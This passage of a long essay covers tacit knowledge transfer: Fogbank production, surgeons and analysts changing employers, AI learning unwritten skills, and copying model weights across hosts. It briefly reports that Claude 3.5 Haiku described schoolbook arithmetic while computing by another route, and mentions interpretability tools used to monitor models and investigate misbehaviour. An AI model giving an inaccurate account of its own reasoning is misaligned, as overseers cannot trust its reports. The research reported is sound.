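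In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that the agency in charge of the weapons had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The agency built a new facility, spent $69 million solving the production problems, and fell about a year behind schedule.

An article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal described the cause that same year. The new staff had worked out the old process and could make Fogbank, but some of it was not good enough. They eventually traced the problem to a raw material that had once contained an impurity essential to the final product. Modern purification was removing that impurity. The original workers had not known that it mattered, so they had no reason to write it down.

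Better interviews with the retiring staff would therefore not have been enough, because the old workers had succeeded partly because of something they did not know about. The laser builders had likewise copied a short wire without knowing why, but they could look at the wire in another laboratory. If the old plant had still been running, chemists could have compared the materials in both plants at each stage and would probably have found the difference sooner.

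This is only one case, and outsiders cannot check most of the details because the material is classified. The case is unusual because the people involved found out what was missing. A company that gives up on a transfer may never learn whether the practice was unsuitable or the company failed to copy one part of it.

### Surgeons who work at two hospitals

Moving a person may seem safer than moving a practice, because a surgeon brings along the skill and experience gained from thousands of operations, including the parts the surgeon could never explain. Huckman and Pisano tested how much of a surgeon's performance carries over from one hospital to another in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006). They gave the details in a working paper, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003).

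In studies of people who change jobs, the effect of the move is hard to separate from the effects of getting older and more experienced. Huckman and Pisano avoided this problem by studying heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, about 30% of whom operated at more than one hospital in an average quarter. They used records of all the coronary bypass operations in the state in 1994 and 1995, which covered more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals.

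They measured performance by whether the patient died in the hospital. Good surgeons may attract sicker patients, so the death rates need adjusting:

risk-adjusted rate = (observed death rate / expected death rate) × state average

The expected rate comes from the patients' age, illnesses and condition on arrival. The surgeon the paper calls Doctor D had an adjusted death rate of 0.7% at one hospital and 3.6% at another. The unadjusted figures work out to one death in 143 operations at the first hospital and five in 74 at the second. Huckman and Pisano chose this surgeon as a striking example, and among so many surgeons chance alone could produce a case like this.

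Their main test used all the surgeons. For each operation, they separately counted the bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter at the same hospital and at other hospitals. If the skill belonged entirely to the surgeon, practice at other hospitals should have helped as much as practice at the same one.

The benefit of a surgeon's practice at one hospital did not appear to carry over to another. An increase of one standard deviation in a surgeon's operations at the same hospital (about 18 more in the quarter) went with a drop of 0.34 percentage points in the patient's risk of dying, nearly a fifth of the typical 1.8% risk. An increase of one standard deviation at other hospitals (10 more operations) went with a drop of only 0.01 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

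Practice at other hospitals could still have some value, because the estimate of its effect is imprecise. The margin of error includes a benefit per operation almost as large as the one at the same hospital. Comparing the two effects directly is more informative. If they were equal, a difference as large as the one Huckman and Pisano found would turn up by chance about 3% of the time.

Selection may account for some of the difference. Surgeons might send certain patients to certain hospitals for reasons the records don't capture. Good results at a hospital might also bring a surgeon more patients there. Huckman and Pisano used the previous quarter's operations, which this quarter's results could not affect, and they controlled for how good each surgeon and each hospital was overall. But a surgeon may have worked especially well at one hospital all along, and referring doctors may have noticed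 and sent more patients there.

Another possible explanation is influence, since a surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business may be able to insist on the best nurses. Huckman and Pisano used the surgeon's share of all the hospital's bypasses as a rough measure of influence. Including it reduced the benefit of practice at the same hospital from 0.33 to 0.26 points, and the difference between practice there and elsewhere was no longer statistically clear. They conclude that familiarity with the hospital matters as well as influence. This seems likely, but the evidence for it is weaker, and they call it "preliminary" in the published version, as quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist (2009).

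Familiarity may largely mean knowing one's colleagues. The surgeons moved between hospitals, but most of the nurses, anesthesiologists and technicians did not. In *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, Chen (2021) studied two heart procedures using claims to Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers older Americans. Deaths within 30 days were 10–14% lower when the doctor performing the procedure had one standard deviation more experience working with the physicians caring for the patient. So missing colleagues could explain a good part of what Huckman and Pisano found. A surgeon who arrives alone would still face the loss, but this suggests that a hospital could reduce it by hiring several people who already work well together.

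The total effect was moderate. Huckman and Pisano estimated that Pennsylvania would have had about 12 fewer deaths a year, out of 598, if every surgeon who split time between hospitals had operated only at their main one. The death rate of a surgeon with a 60/40 split would have fallen from 3% to about 2.7%. These estimates assume that all surgeons and hospitals are otherwise equally good.

### Star analysts who change banks

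*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) studied people who changed employers. It followed 1,052 stock and bond analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. It counted an analyst as a star if the finance magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked him or her among the four best in an industry in any of those years. The magazine bases its rankings on the votes of professional investors.

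In a study of Wall Street analysts by Groysberg and colleagues, 46% did poorly in the year after they changed banks. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. This happened even though analysts who change banks usually keep the same industry and clients, and rarely need to move house because most work in the New York area. About 85% of the people interviewed for the study thought that an analyst's performance did not depend on the employer.

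The result depended on which bank the analyst joined. Groysberg and colleagues separated the six biggest banks from the other 72, where analysts had fewer resources.

| Move | Share of moves | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Between banks with similar capabilities | 57% | Lower for two years, then back to normal |
| From one of the six biggest to a smaller bank | About 25% | The largest drop |
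| From a smaller bank to one of the six biggest | 18% | Often no drop, but no improvement |

One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information from a company. The analyst said an assistant at Merrill would have needed less than an hour.

Selection is a serious worry here because banks hire analysts who have just done very well. An exceptional year usually involves some luck, so the next year will probably be worse even if the analyst stays put, an effect called regression to the mean. But luck alone should produce a decline in movers of every kind. *Can They Take It With Them?*, a later paper on star analysts, reports no significant decline among those who moved to more capable firms or brought teammates along. The drop was worst for those who moved alone or to weaker firms.

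This is good evidence that resources and colleagues matter, but the analysts did not move at random. A top bank can choose analysts who are still improving, while one whose work has begun to slip may have to settle for a smaller bank. A bank may agree to hire a whole team only if its leader is outstanding. Many of the analysts also moved again, 36% within three years and another 29% in the next two, so the five-year results include people who had changed employers more than once.

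It is also unclear whether the analysts became less skilled or only ranked lower. Investors vote partly on how accessible an analyst is and how good the service is. A smaller bank has fewer salespeople to pass on an analyst's ideas, so the analyst may lose votes while making equally good forecasts. Groysberg and colleagues also found that other managers sometimes resented a newcomer's pay and withheld information. An analyst who has exchanged helpful colleagues for unhelpful ones may do worse without having lost any knowledge.

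### What one pizza store learns from another

Experience also seems to stay within a group of stores that share an owner. For *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), Darr, Argote and Epple collected weekly data for a year and a half from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania. The stores were franchises of one corporation, owned by ten franchisees. The cost of making a pizza fell significantly as a store gained experience. Experience at one store also lowered costs at other stores with the same owner, but not at stores with different owners.

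The stores forgot quickly as well. A standard way to model forgetting is to treat experience as a stock that shrinks a little every week:

K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the stock of experience in week t, q(t) is the number of pizzas made that week, and λ is the fraction of the old stock that survives from one week to the next. If λ is 1, nothing is forgotten and K is the number of pizzas the store has ever made. If λ is 0.84, a store that stops making pizzas loses about half its experience in four weeks, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. Staff turnover is an obvious explanation for forgetting in fast food.

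Selection may explain some of the apparent transfer between stores. Stores with the same owner may share a supplier, and if cheese becomes cheaper for all of them at once, they can appear to be learning from each other. A good owner may also improve several stores in the same month without any store learning from another.

Kalnins and Mayer (2004), in *Franchising, ownership, and experience*, suggest that what an owner learns is tacit and particular to the area, so it is mainly useful locally. The corporation usually writes down what it learns, so its experience should also help distant restaurants. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why knowledge didn't pass between stores with different owners in the study by Darr and colleagues. Those stores were in the same corner of one state and sold the same brand of pizza, so a trick that worked in one would probably have worked in another.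 It seems more likely that managers with different owners seldom talked or had little reason to help each other.

### How much belongs to the setting?

Some performance may come from the combination of a worker and an institution, so figures that divide it between the two can mislead someone who wants to move the worker. For example, Groysberg and colleagues cite a study of 2,086 mutual fund managers that attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution.

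Suppose a branch with an ordinary adjuster and an ordinary clerk catches 5 of every 100 fraudulent claims. With either the star adjuster or the clerk who used to repair cars, it catches 10. With both, it catches 30. Each of them adds 5 without the other, so 15 of the 30 catches depend on the two working together. If the company has only seen them together, it may send the adjuster to an ordinary branch expecting 30 and get 10.

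Huckman and Pisano looked for this kind of effect, which belongs to neither the surgeon nor the hospital alone, and found good evidence of it. But they could not say whether it came from particular colleagues, the structure of the team or the hospital's routines, and they left that question to future research. If researchers with records of 38,000 operations could not identify the source, a hospital that hires one surgeon is unlikely to know it in advance. The Fogbank staff discovered which part of the old setting they needed only after they had removed it. A company can't eliminate this risk, but it can keep the old branch running, with the clerk still in it, until the new one works.

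## Can an AI model learn what people never wrote down?

The insurance company might try to put the good branch's skill into an AI model instead of training a second branch to catch fraud. For most of the history of computing, this project would have failed because the adjusters cannot write down everything they do.

A traditional program does only what a programmer has spelled out. People crack eggs on the edge of a bowl and write persuasive paragraphs without knowing the rules they follow, so nobody can program those rules. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this difficulty "Polanyi's paradox", after Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. He used it to explain why computers had taken over a lot of bookkeeping but little of the work that requires judgment or flexibility.

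Programmers had tried to get around the problem by interviewing experts. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes the expert systems of the 1980s, which contained hundreds or thousands of "if… then" rules taken from such interviews. They helped to diagnose diseases and recommend loans, but had limited commercial success. Even the rules that experts could state went out of date, because rules in a program stay fixed while the society they describe keeps changing (Collins, 2024, *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*).

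### Learning from examples

With machine learning, nobody has to state the rule. Suppose the company gives a very simple model two facts about each past claim. x₁ is 1 if the policy is new, x₂ is 1 if the receipts are vague, and otherwise they are 0. The model calculates a probability of fraud:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

Both weights, w₁ and w₂, start at 0, so at first every claim gets a probability of 50%. After each claim, the training program compares p with the true answer y, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest claim, and adjusts each weight:

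new w = old w + (y − p)x

1. The first claim has a new policy and vague receipts, and it was fraudulent. Since p was 0.5, both weights rise by 0.5.
2. The second claim has a new policy and clear receipts, and it was honest. The model gives it a 62% chance of fraud, which is too high, so the weight for new policies drops by 0.62 to −0.12. The weight for vague receipts stays at 0.5, because this claim had none.

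After two claims, the model already treats vague receipts as the more suspicious sign, though nobody gave it that rule. Two claims are far too few for a reliable result, but the same procedure works on two million.

In this example a person still had to choose the two facts. A large language model has billions of weights and works from the text itself, so training can also find signs that nobody has named. In its basic training, the model learns grammar by predicting the next word of a passage, and the passage supplies the right answer. Collins once used forming acceptable sentences in one's own language as his example of knowledge that people can get only by unconscious imitation. Language models now form such sentences very well, having learned from text that is mostly not about grammar. So an AI model can learn at least one large body of knowledge that people never wrote down.

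But training picks up any regularity that helps with the examples, including ones that are useless elsewhere. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image model that seemed to recognize horses but was really responding to a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training set. The choice of "true answer" also matters. If the insurance company uses its best adjuster's verdicts, and the adjuster has been reacting to bad handwriting, the model will learn to react to it too.

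### A tool that learned from the best support agents

The best-known test of whether a model can pick up workers' unwritten habits is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong.

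The tool used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The tool's developers trained the model further on past chats, labeled with how long each had taken and whether the agent had solved the problem. They gave extra weight to chats by top performers. They hoped the model would learn things that are hard to put into instructions, such as when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer. While an agent chatted, the tool suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

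The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because only two people were available to train the agents to use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare the change in each agent's results once the agent had the tool with the change over the same months among agents still waiting for it.

| Agents | Issues resolved per hour | Quality of the chats |
|---|---|---|
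| All | Up 0.30 (15%) | No clear change |
| Least skilled fifth | Up 0.5 (36%) | Better |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change | Slightly worse |
| Less than a month in the job | Up 0.7 | Better |
| More than a year in the job | No effect | Slightly worse |

New agents who had the tool from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate that those without it took eight to ten months to reach.

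Managers chose who got the tool first, and the chosen agents were already somewhat better than the rest. Comparing each agent with their own earlier results removes much of this bias. A small randomized pilot gave similar results, although the researchers had no data on its control group and had to compare the treated agents with everyone else.

It is harder to show that the tool worked by spreading the best agents' habits. The pattern of gains fits this explanation, because agents who already had those habits would gain little from the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured how similar the agents' messages were, on a scale where 1 means the same content. The similarity between strong and weak agents stayed at about 0.55 without the tool and rose to 0.61 with it, and the weaker agents changed their writing more. The researchers call this only suggestive, since the topics of the chats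 may have changed too. Pasting in replies from the same tool would also make strong and weak agents' messages more alike, whoever the tool had learned from.

Software failures provided a better test. When the tool was down, agents who had been using it still finished chats faster than before they got it. The improvement was larger after three months of use than after one, and it appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. So some of the skill seems to have passed from the best agents to the model and from the model to other agents. The estimates are noisy because failures were rare, and agents who follow suggestions may be more eager to learn.

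Other firms may not get the same result. *Generative AI at Work* covers one tool at one company whose products changed little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI assistance improved the conversations but not how well agents resolved the underlying problems. The assistance also disrupted the top agents' work.

Support chat is also unusually favorable for learning tacit knowledge, because nearly everything an agent does for a customer ends up as text, and the company can soon tell whether it worked. An insurance adjuster who visits a garage and notices fresh mud on the tires of a supposedly damaged car leaves no record of what they saw.

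### Skills of the hand

People have written little about how hard to grip a bolt, but a model can also learn from examples of movement. In one common method, a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the commands, and the model learns which commands go with which images. The operator does not have to explain anything, just as the baker in Osaka did not have to explain kneading.

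In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. It succeeded 96% of the time, so it would still need someone nearby. But the result is good evidence that machines can learn some somatic knowledge, the kind Collins locates in the body and brain. Matsushita's engineers spent a year finding a mechanism for one motion in their bread machine, whereas a robot that learns from examples can pick up a new motion without anyone designing a mechanism for it.

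The robot may acquire a different skill from the worker's. Its hands have different joints and a different sense of touch, so it may grip a part in a way that no person would. Thornton's objection to the robot cyclist applies here too, since the worker learns nothing from the robot's success about their own way of doing the task. This difference probably won't matter to the carmaker as long as the robot puts the right parts in the box.

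### Does the model know it, or only act as if it did?

A model that gives the right answers might have learned something general or just memorized its examples. The difference matters to a company because a model that has memorized ten thousand old claims will be little help with a new one. Budding, a philosopher at Eindhoven, uses Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge to explain what the difference is.

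An expert system has explicit knowledge of a rule because the rule is stored in it. At the other extreme, a system may merely conform to a rule, which means that its answers match the rule whatever goes on inside. Davies's tacit knowledge lies in between. The system stores no statement of the rule, but something inside it does the rule's work. Davies set three conditions in 1990:

1. **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must stand for something, as words do.
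2. **Causal systematicity.** Where a group of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one component in the system must be responsible for all of them. Davies calls this component a causal common factor.
3. **Syntactic structure.** Inputs with related meanings must share some property that leads the system to process them with the same component.

Suppose two systems both answer "Paris" to twenty differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. The first has a separate route for each wording, and the second uses one component for all twenty. Nobody can tell them apart by asking these questions, but changing one route in the first system would alter one answer, while changing the shared component in the second would alter all twenty.

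Davies thought that neural networks, the type of program that includes language models, fail the third condition. A network represents "coffee" by a slightly different pattern of activity in "a cup of coffee" than in "drinking coffee", so the two phrases have no identical property in common. Budding replies that requiring an identical property is too strict. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar strings of numbers, and she argues that this is enough for the models to process them in similar ways.

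For the second condition, she relies on a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They altered some weights in an early language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also answered Rome when prompted in other words, while its answers about most unrelated facts stayed the same. This is roughly what one would expect if they had changed a common factor.

Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to other wordings, and some affected other facts. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where Meng's method had located the fact. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses shared machinery for related questions than it is of where that machinery is.

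Davies and Polanyi also mean different things by "tacit". The location of the Eiffel Tower is in any guidebook, so it is explicit knowledge for people even if the model holds it tacitly. Budding's argument is about how a model holds what it has learned, and it leaves open whether the model can learn what people hold tacitly. The customer support study provides evidence on that question but almost none about the inside of the model. An insurance company would want both kinds of evidence, since a tool can imitate the best adjusters on familiar claims without having learned anything that applies to new types of fraud.

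A model may also be unable to tell people what it has learned. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced the calculation inside the network and found two parallel paths. One estimated the total at about 92, while the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1.

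Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing it. Similarly, if the company asks its model why a claim looks suspicious, the model may give reasons it learned from fraud textbooks even when it reached its verdict another way. Polanyi's slogan would then apply to the model as well as to the adjusters, but the company would have one advantage with the model, because researchers can trace a calculation inside it in a way that nobody can with an adjuster.

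### What physicists say to each other

Collins's objection concerns knowledge that leaves no record, unlike the work in the examples so far. He accepts that language models are much closer to human learners than expert systems were. He even holds that people can learn most of what a community knows by immersing themselves in its language, without doing its work. But he thinks it is a mistake to treat the internet as the sum of human knowledge. Children learn from their families, and research scientists learn from a few close colleagues, both by talking in small groups whose members trust each other. A language model starts with the written word and misses these conversations.

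*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of a fringe paper in which a physics professor argued that the standard gravitational-wave detectors, which send light through a vacuum, could not work the way physicists believed. Collins sent it to several specialists. One called it professionally done, with clear text and mostly explained equations, but they all recognized it as fringe work and decided not to study it.

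When asked why, they said they had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, and the journal's contributors mostly cited each other. The style also seemed wrong, and they thought the time for attacks on relativity had passed. Collins added that a long apprenticeship had taught them where to direct their attention. He and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking among themselves, when almost nothing about a new idea has been published. A language model has no access to these conversations.

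The argument is more convincing for new ideas than for this paper. A model could check several of the physicists' reasons in public records, for example by looking up the author's publications or who cites the journal, and Collins and Thorne allow that it might "stumble on" similar criteria from written sources alone. Their comparison would be stronger if they had also asked some models to judge the paper. Their better argument is that the physicists were willing to consider a wild idea if it came from someone they respected, since for years that respect may be expressed only in conversation.

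### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also claim, much more broadly, that language models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing down more answers. Their evidence is a set of variations on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one containing a car and the other two containing goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the remaining boxes to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a switch. The contestant should accept, because the first box has a 1/3 chance of containing the car and the other closed box has a 2/3 chance.

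In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still advised switching doors, although the contestant could see the car. About a year later, models got this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed the puzzle online in the meantime, or because developers had corrected the answer by hand.

In April 2025 they tried a version nobody had discussed, in which survivors of an apocalypse play the game. The answer from all 20 models they tested was to switch, and none of the answers took into account that a survivor might prefer a goat to a car. All ten people whose answers they used thought of this. Someone who wants a goat does better keeping the first box, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one, than switching to the other closed box, which has a 1/3 chance. One person proposed taking the goat in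 the open box.

The difference is real, but the test makes it look larger than it is. Fourteen people replied, and Collins and Thorne left out two who gave no reason for their answer and two who disputed the solution to the original puzzle. Counting everyone, 10 out of 14 mentioned the value of a goat. The models may also have treated the question as a well-known puzzle with a conventional goal, which is how an examiner would usually mean it. The models tested all date from early 2025 or before.

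Collins and Thorne predicted that models would soon handle the new version, because their own paper would make the answer public. If later models succeed, that will be weak evidence of better reasoning, since they may have read the paper. A fairer test would use new puzzles every time and keep them unpublished.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics offers a harder test of the broader claim, because nobody can have written down the solution to an open problem. In November 2026 a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public model from Anthropic, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one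 of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof checker Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had read and understood it. Later that month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. The method makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the network's size, a combination researchers had sought for decades. Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

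Collins and Thorne wrote that models fail at questions the written record does not discuss, and that they match doctoral students at searching the literature but not at original thought. The second claim no longer holds. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and a committee of outside experts accepted it in November. The first claim can still be partly defended, because people had discussed problems like this one in print for years and only the answers were missing. The proof also builds on earlier human work, which the committee complained that OpenAI had not properly credited (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026). But human mathematicians build on earlier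 work too, and nobody concludes from this that the intelligence lies entirely in their predecessors.

Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so fully about methods that progress consists of solving predefined puzzles. They expect computers to do well there. Mathematics may qualify, because mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof. If it does, the exception covers some of the most difficult thinking people do and leaves little of the general claim.

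The narrower claim about private talk still holds. A computer program can check whether a proof is correct, much as burning the wall showed that a laser worked. A model can therefore try many ideas and learn which ones succeed without hearing what mathematicians say to each other. Programs learned chess in a similar way, by playing against themselves. A physicist deciding which papers to ignore can't check the decision like this, at least not for many years. Nor can an adjuster who lets a suspicious claim through, unless someone later uncovers the fraud.

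### Recording the talk

A company can record talk that would otherwise leave no trace by transcribing meetings and phone calls. It can also log which documents people open and what they change before sending a letter. It probably has a good deal of its talk on record already in emails and text messages, which Collins and Thorne count as a continuation of conversation when the people writing them know each other.

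They accept that speech could give models more of the tacit knowledge on which science depends, but they call the prospect dangerous. Scientists control who takes part in their discussions, whereas a model trained on everyone's speech would learn from cranks as well as experts. This worry has less force inside a firm, which can decide whose meetings to use. Their other reservation is harder to answer. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational wave physicists, with access to their talk, and says he still lacked something because he had never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. A model has read far more physics than Collins has, but only a test could show whether reading can replace the apprenticeship.

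Recordings would help most with relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but don't. An adjuster may tell a colleague to call the garage before lunch, when the owner's son answers the phone, but would never think to put that in a manual. A transcript will miss whatever everyone present takes for granted, such as that the team sees original receipts and not scans. A log of the documents they handled might show that. Neither record would have preserved how to make Fogbank, because the workers didn't know about the impurity.

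Recordings also lack the labels that made the support chats so useful, which told the company which chats had ended well. An insurance company usually learns the truth only about claims that someone investigated. If its adjusters investigate one claim in twenty, the other nineteen go into the records as honest, including any frauds that nobody suspected. A model trained on these records can learn to flag the kinds of claims that adjusters already suspect, but it will have a hard time learning to detect the frauds they miss.

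People may also change what they say once they know that a model will learn from it. Some of the laser physicists answered visitors truthfully but left things out, and an adjuster whose recorded remarks might train a replacement has a stronger motive to do the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that a top support agent now produces both solved problems and training data, and suggest that firms may need to pay for the data too. They also found that top agents followed the tool's suggestions more and more, even though this made their chats slightly worse. If that continues, later versions of the tool will learn partly from chats that an earlier version helped to write. A firm that wants examples free of the tool's influence may have to pay some of its best people to keep working without it.

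## Which barriers disappear when model weights are copied exactly?

Getting the adjusters' skill into a model takes thousands of examples and some way to tell which cases turned out well. Copying the finished model is much easier. A computer copies the numbers from one file to another and can then check that the two files match exactly. Nobody has to explain the work to the copy, train it, or know what any of the numbers does. If the model has learned to detect a sign of fraud that no adjuster ever put into words, or to react to something irrelevant such as bad handwriting, the copy will do the same.

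The early laser builders had to decide which parts of a working laser to copy, and some of them made a wire too long. Copying a file requires no such decision. Intel's Copy Exactly rule is also meant to produce an exact copy, but Intel's engineers need many measurements to check whether they have one.

### Szulanski's nine barriers

Suppose the branch that is good at catching fraud now relies on an AI model, and the company wants to give a second branch an exact copy. Copying removes some of Szulanski's nine barriers, leaves others unchanged, and shifts others from the copy to somebody else.

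| Barrier | With an exact copy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | Moved | The copy understands whatever the original does, but someone has to know how to run it |
| Causal ambiguity | Moved | Nobody needs to know why the model works to copy it, but anyone who wants to change it does |
| Arduous relationship | Removed | The copy has nothing to ask the original |
| Recipient lacks motivation | Removed | A new copy has no old method to defend, though the branch's staff may |
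| Barren context | Unchanged | A branch that would lose status by admitting that it misses fraud still has a reason not to ask for help |
| Unproven knowledge | Unchanged | A copy comes with no more proof than the original had |
| Source seems unreliable | Moved | The branch doesn't depend on a rival's account of its methods, but it has to trust whoever supplies and runs the file |
| Source lacks motivation | Moved | The model cannot hide its tricks from its copy, but its owner can refuse to release the weights |
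| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | Moved | The weights do not forget or resign, but whoever runs the model can change its settings or withdraw it |

Causal ambiguity, an arduous relationship and a lack of absorptive capacity had the largest statistical weights in Szulanski's survey, and none of them prevents a file from being copied exactly. If he was right about their importance, copying model weights should be far less sticky than transferring knowledge between people. The survey covered only human units, so it can't show how much less. Most of the remaining barriers depend on what people decide, such as whether to ask for the model, trust it or let others have it. The managers who blamed motivation for sticky transfers may therefore turn out to be right about AI models, because the knowledge itself is so easy to move.

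### Copying a model without knowing why it works

Causal ambiguity protects successful firms from imitators in Lippman and Rumelt's model, but a rival that obtained an AI model's weights could use them without knowing why they work. The owner of a good model therefore has to protect its lead in other ways, such as keeping the weights secret.

The ambiguity becomes a problem again when the company wants to change the model. Suppose the company discovers the model's reaction to bad handwriting and wants to remove it without making the model worse at spotting fraud. No weight is labeled "handwriting", and changing the weights that produce the reaction may also change something useful. In the experiment that edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, some edits also affected unrelated facts.

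Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand models fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses these tools in its monitoring, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

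Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's turn from what it calls ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Two leading teams have now moved away from the goal of a full explanation, which suggests that it is a long way off. Lindsey also gives reasons besides difficulty, writing that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down and that Anthropic needs to investigate cases in which they misbehaved.

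A company can also change a model without understanding it, by training it further or rewriting its instructions, but the change may have effects that even the model's developer would not foresee. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case from April 2026, involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The latest model was wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the agent's standing instructions that limited text between tool uses to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal testing, but the line made the models' code worse. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing individual lines from the instructions, and found that the new line had lowered two models' scores on one test by 3%. Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it.

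Exact copies make such experiments easier. The insurance company can leave one copy alone, change one thing in another and give both the same thousand old claims. It couldn't do this with a human branch, because the staff would remember the claims from the first time. With enough computing power, it can even test all 1,023 combinations of ten changes. The results will show which version does better on those claims, but not why, or whether a change damaged anything the claims don't test.

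### Do identical weights behave identically?

A file of weights does nothing until a computer runs it. A program first arranges the conversation in the format used in training. The chips then calculate a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the model outputs a request to use a tool, such as a search engine, another program has to detect the request and carry it out. Two companies can run the same weights and do any of these steps differently.

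Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so other companies can host them. After complaints about their use of tools, it began to compare the hosts. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, it sent each of them 4,000 requests and compared the responses with those of its own service. It checked whether the model's tool calls (its requests to use a tool) were in a valid format, and whether the model called a tool on the same occasions. It measured the latter with a score called F1:

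F1 = 2 × (requests where both services called a tool) / (requests where the host did + requests where Moonshot did)

These are some of the results for one version of K2 on November 15, 2025:

| Host | Responses with tool calls | Valid format | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | About 84% on repeated runs |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | 80% or more |
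| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

Even Moonshot's own service gave somewhat different results from one run to the next, because K2 picks its tokens partly at random, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80%. Nebius's score implies that it called a tool on only about 485 of the roughly 1,274 requests where Moonshot did.

Moonshot sells access to K2 and so has an interest in making other hosts look worse. But it published the test program and half of the requests, so anyone can check the results. An engineer who tried got an even larger gap. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that K2 at first made only 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. There were three causes:

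1. The prompt should have ended with a marker that tells the model to begin its reply. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only those options that a model's formatting code declares by name, and K2's code had not declared the option for this marker. Without it, the model often just continued the conversation as plain text.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure. K2's formatting code did not expect one and printed it into the prompt as if it were part of the conversation.
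3. K2 expects earlier tool calls in a conversation to have labels in a certain format. If it saw labels from another system, it sometimes imitated them, and vLLM then discarded the call because it could not read the label.

The last problem did not arise on Moonshot's service, which relabels earlier tool calls before the model sees them. Like the short wire on the laser, the relabeling was part of a working installation that people could not copy from the published materials. Moonshot's engineers knew about it and explained it when the problem came up, so it fits Collins's category of mismatched salience better than his category of unrecognized knowledge.

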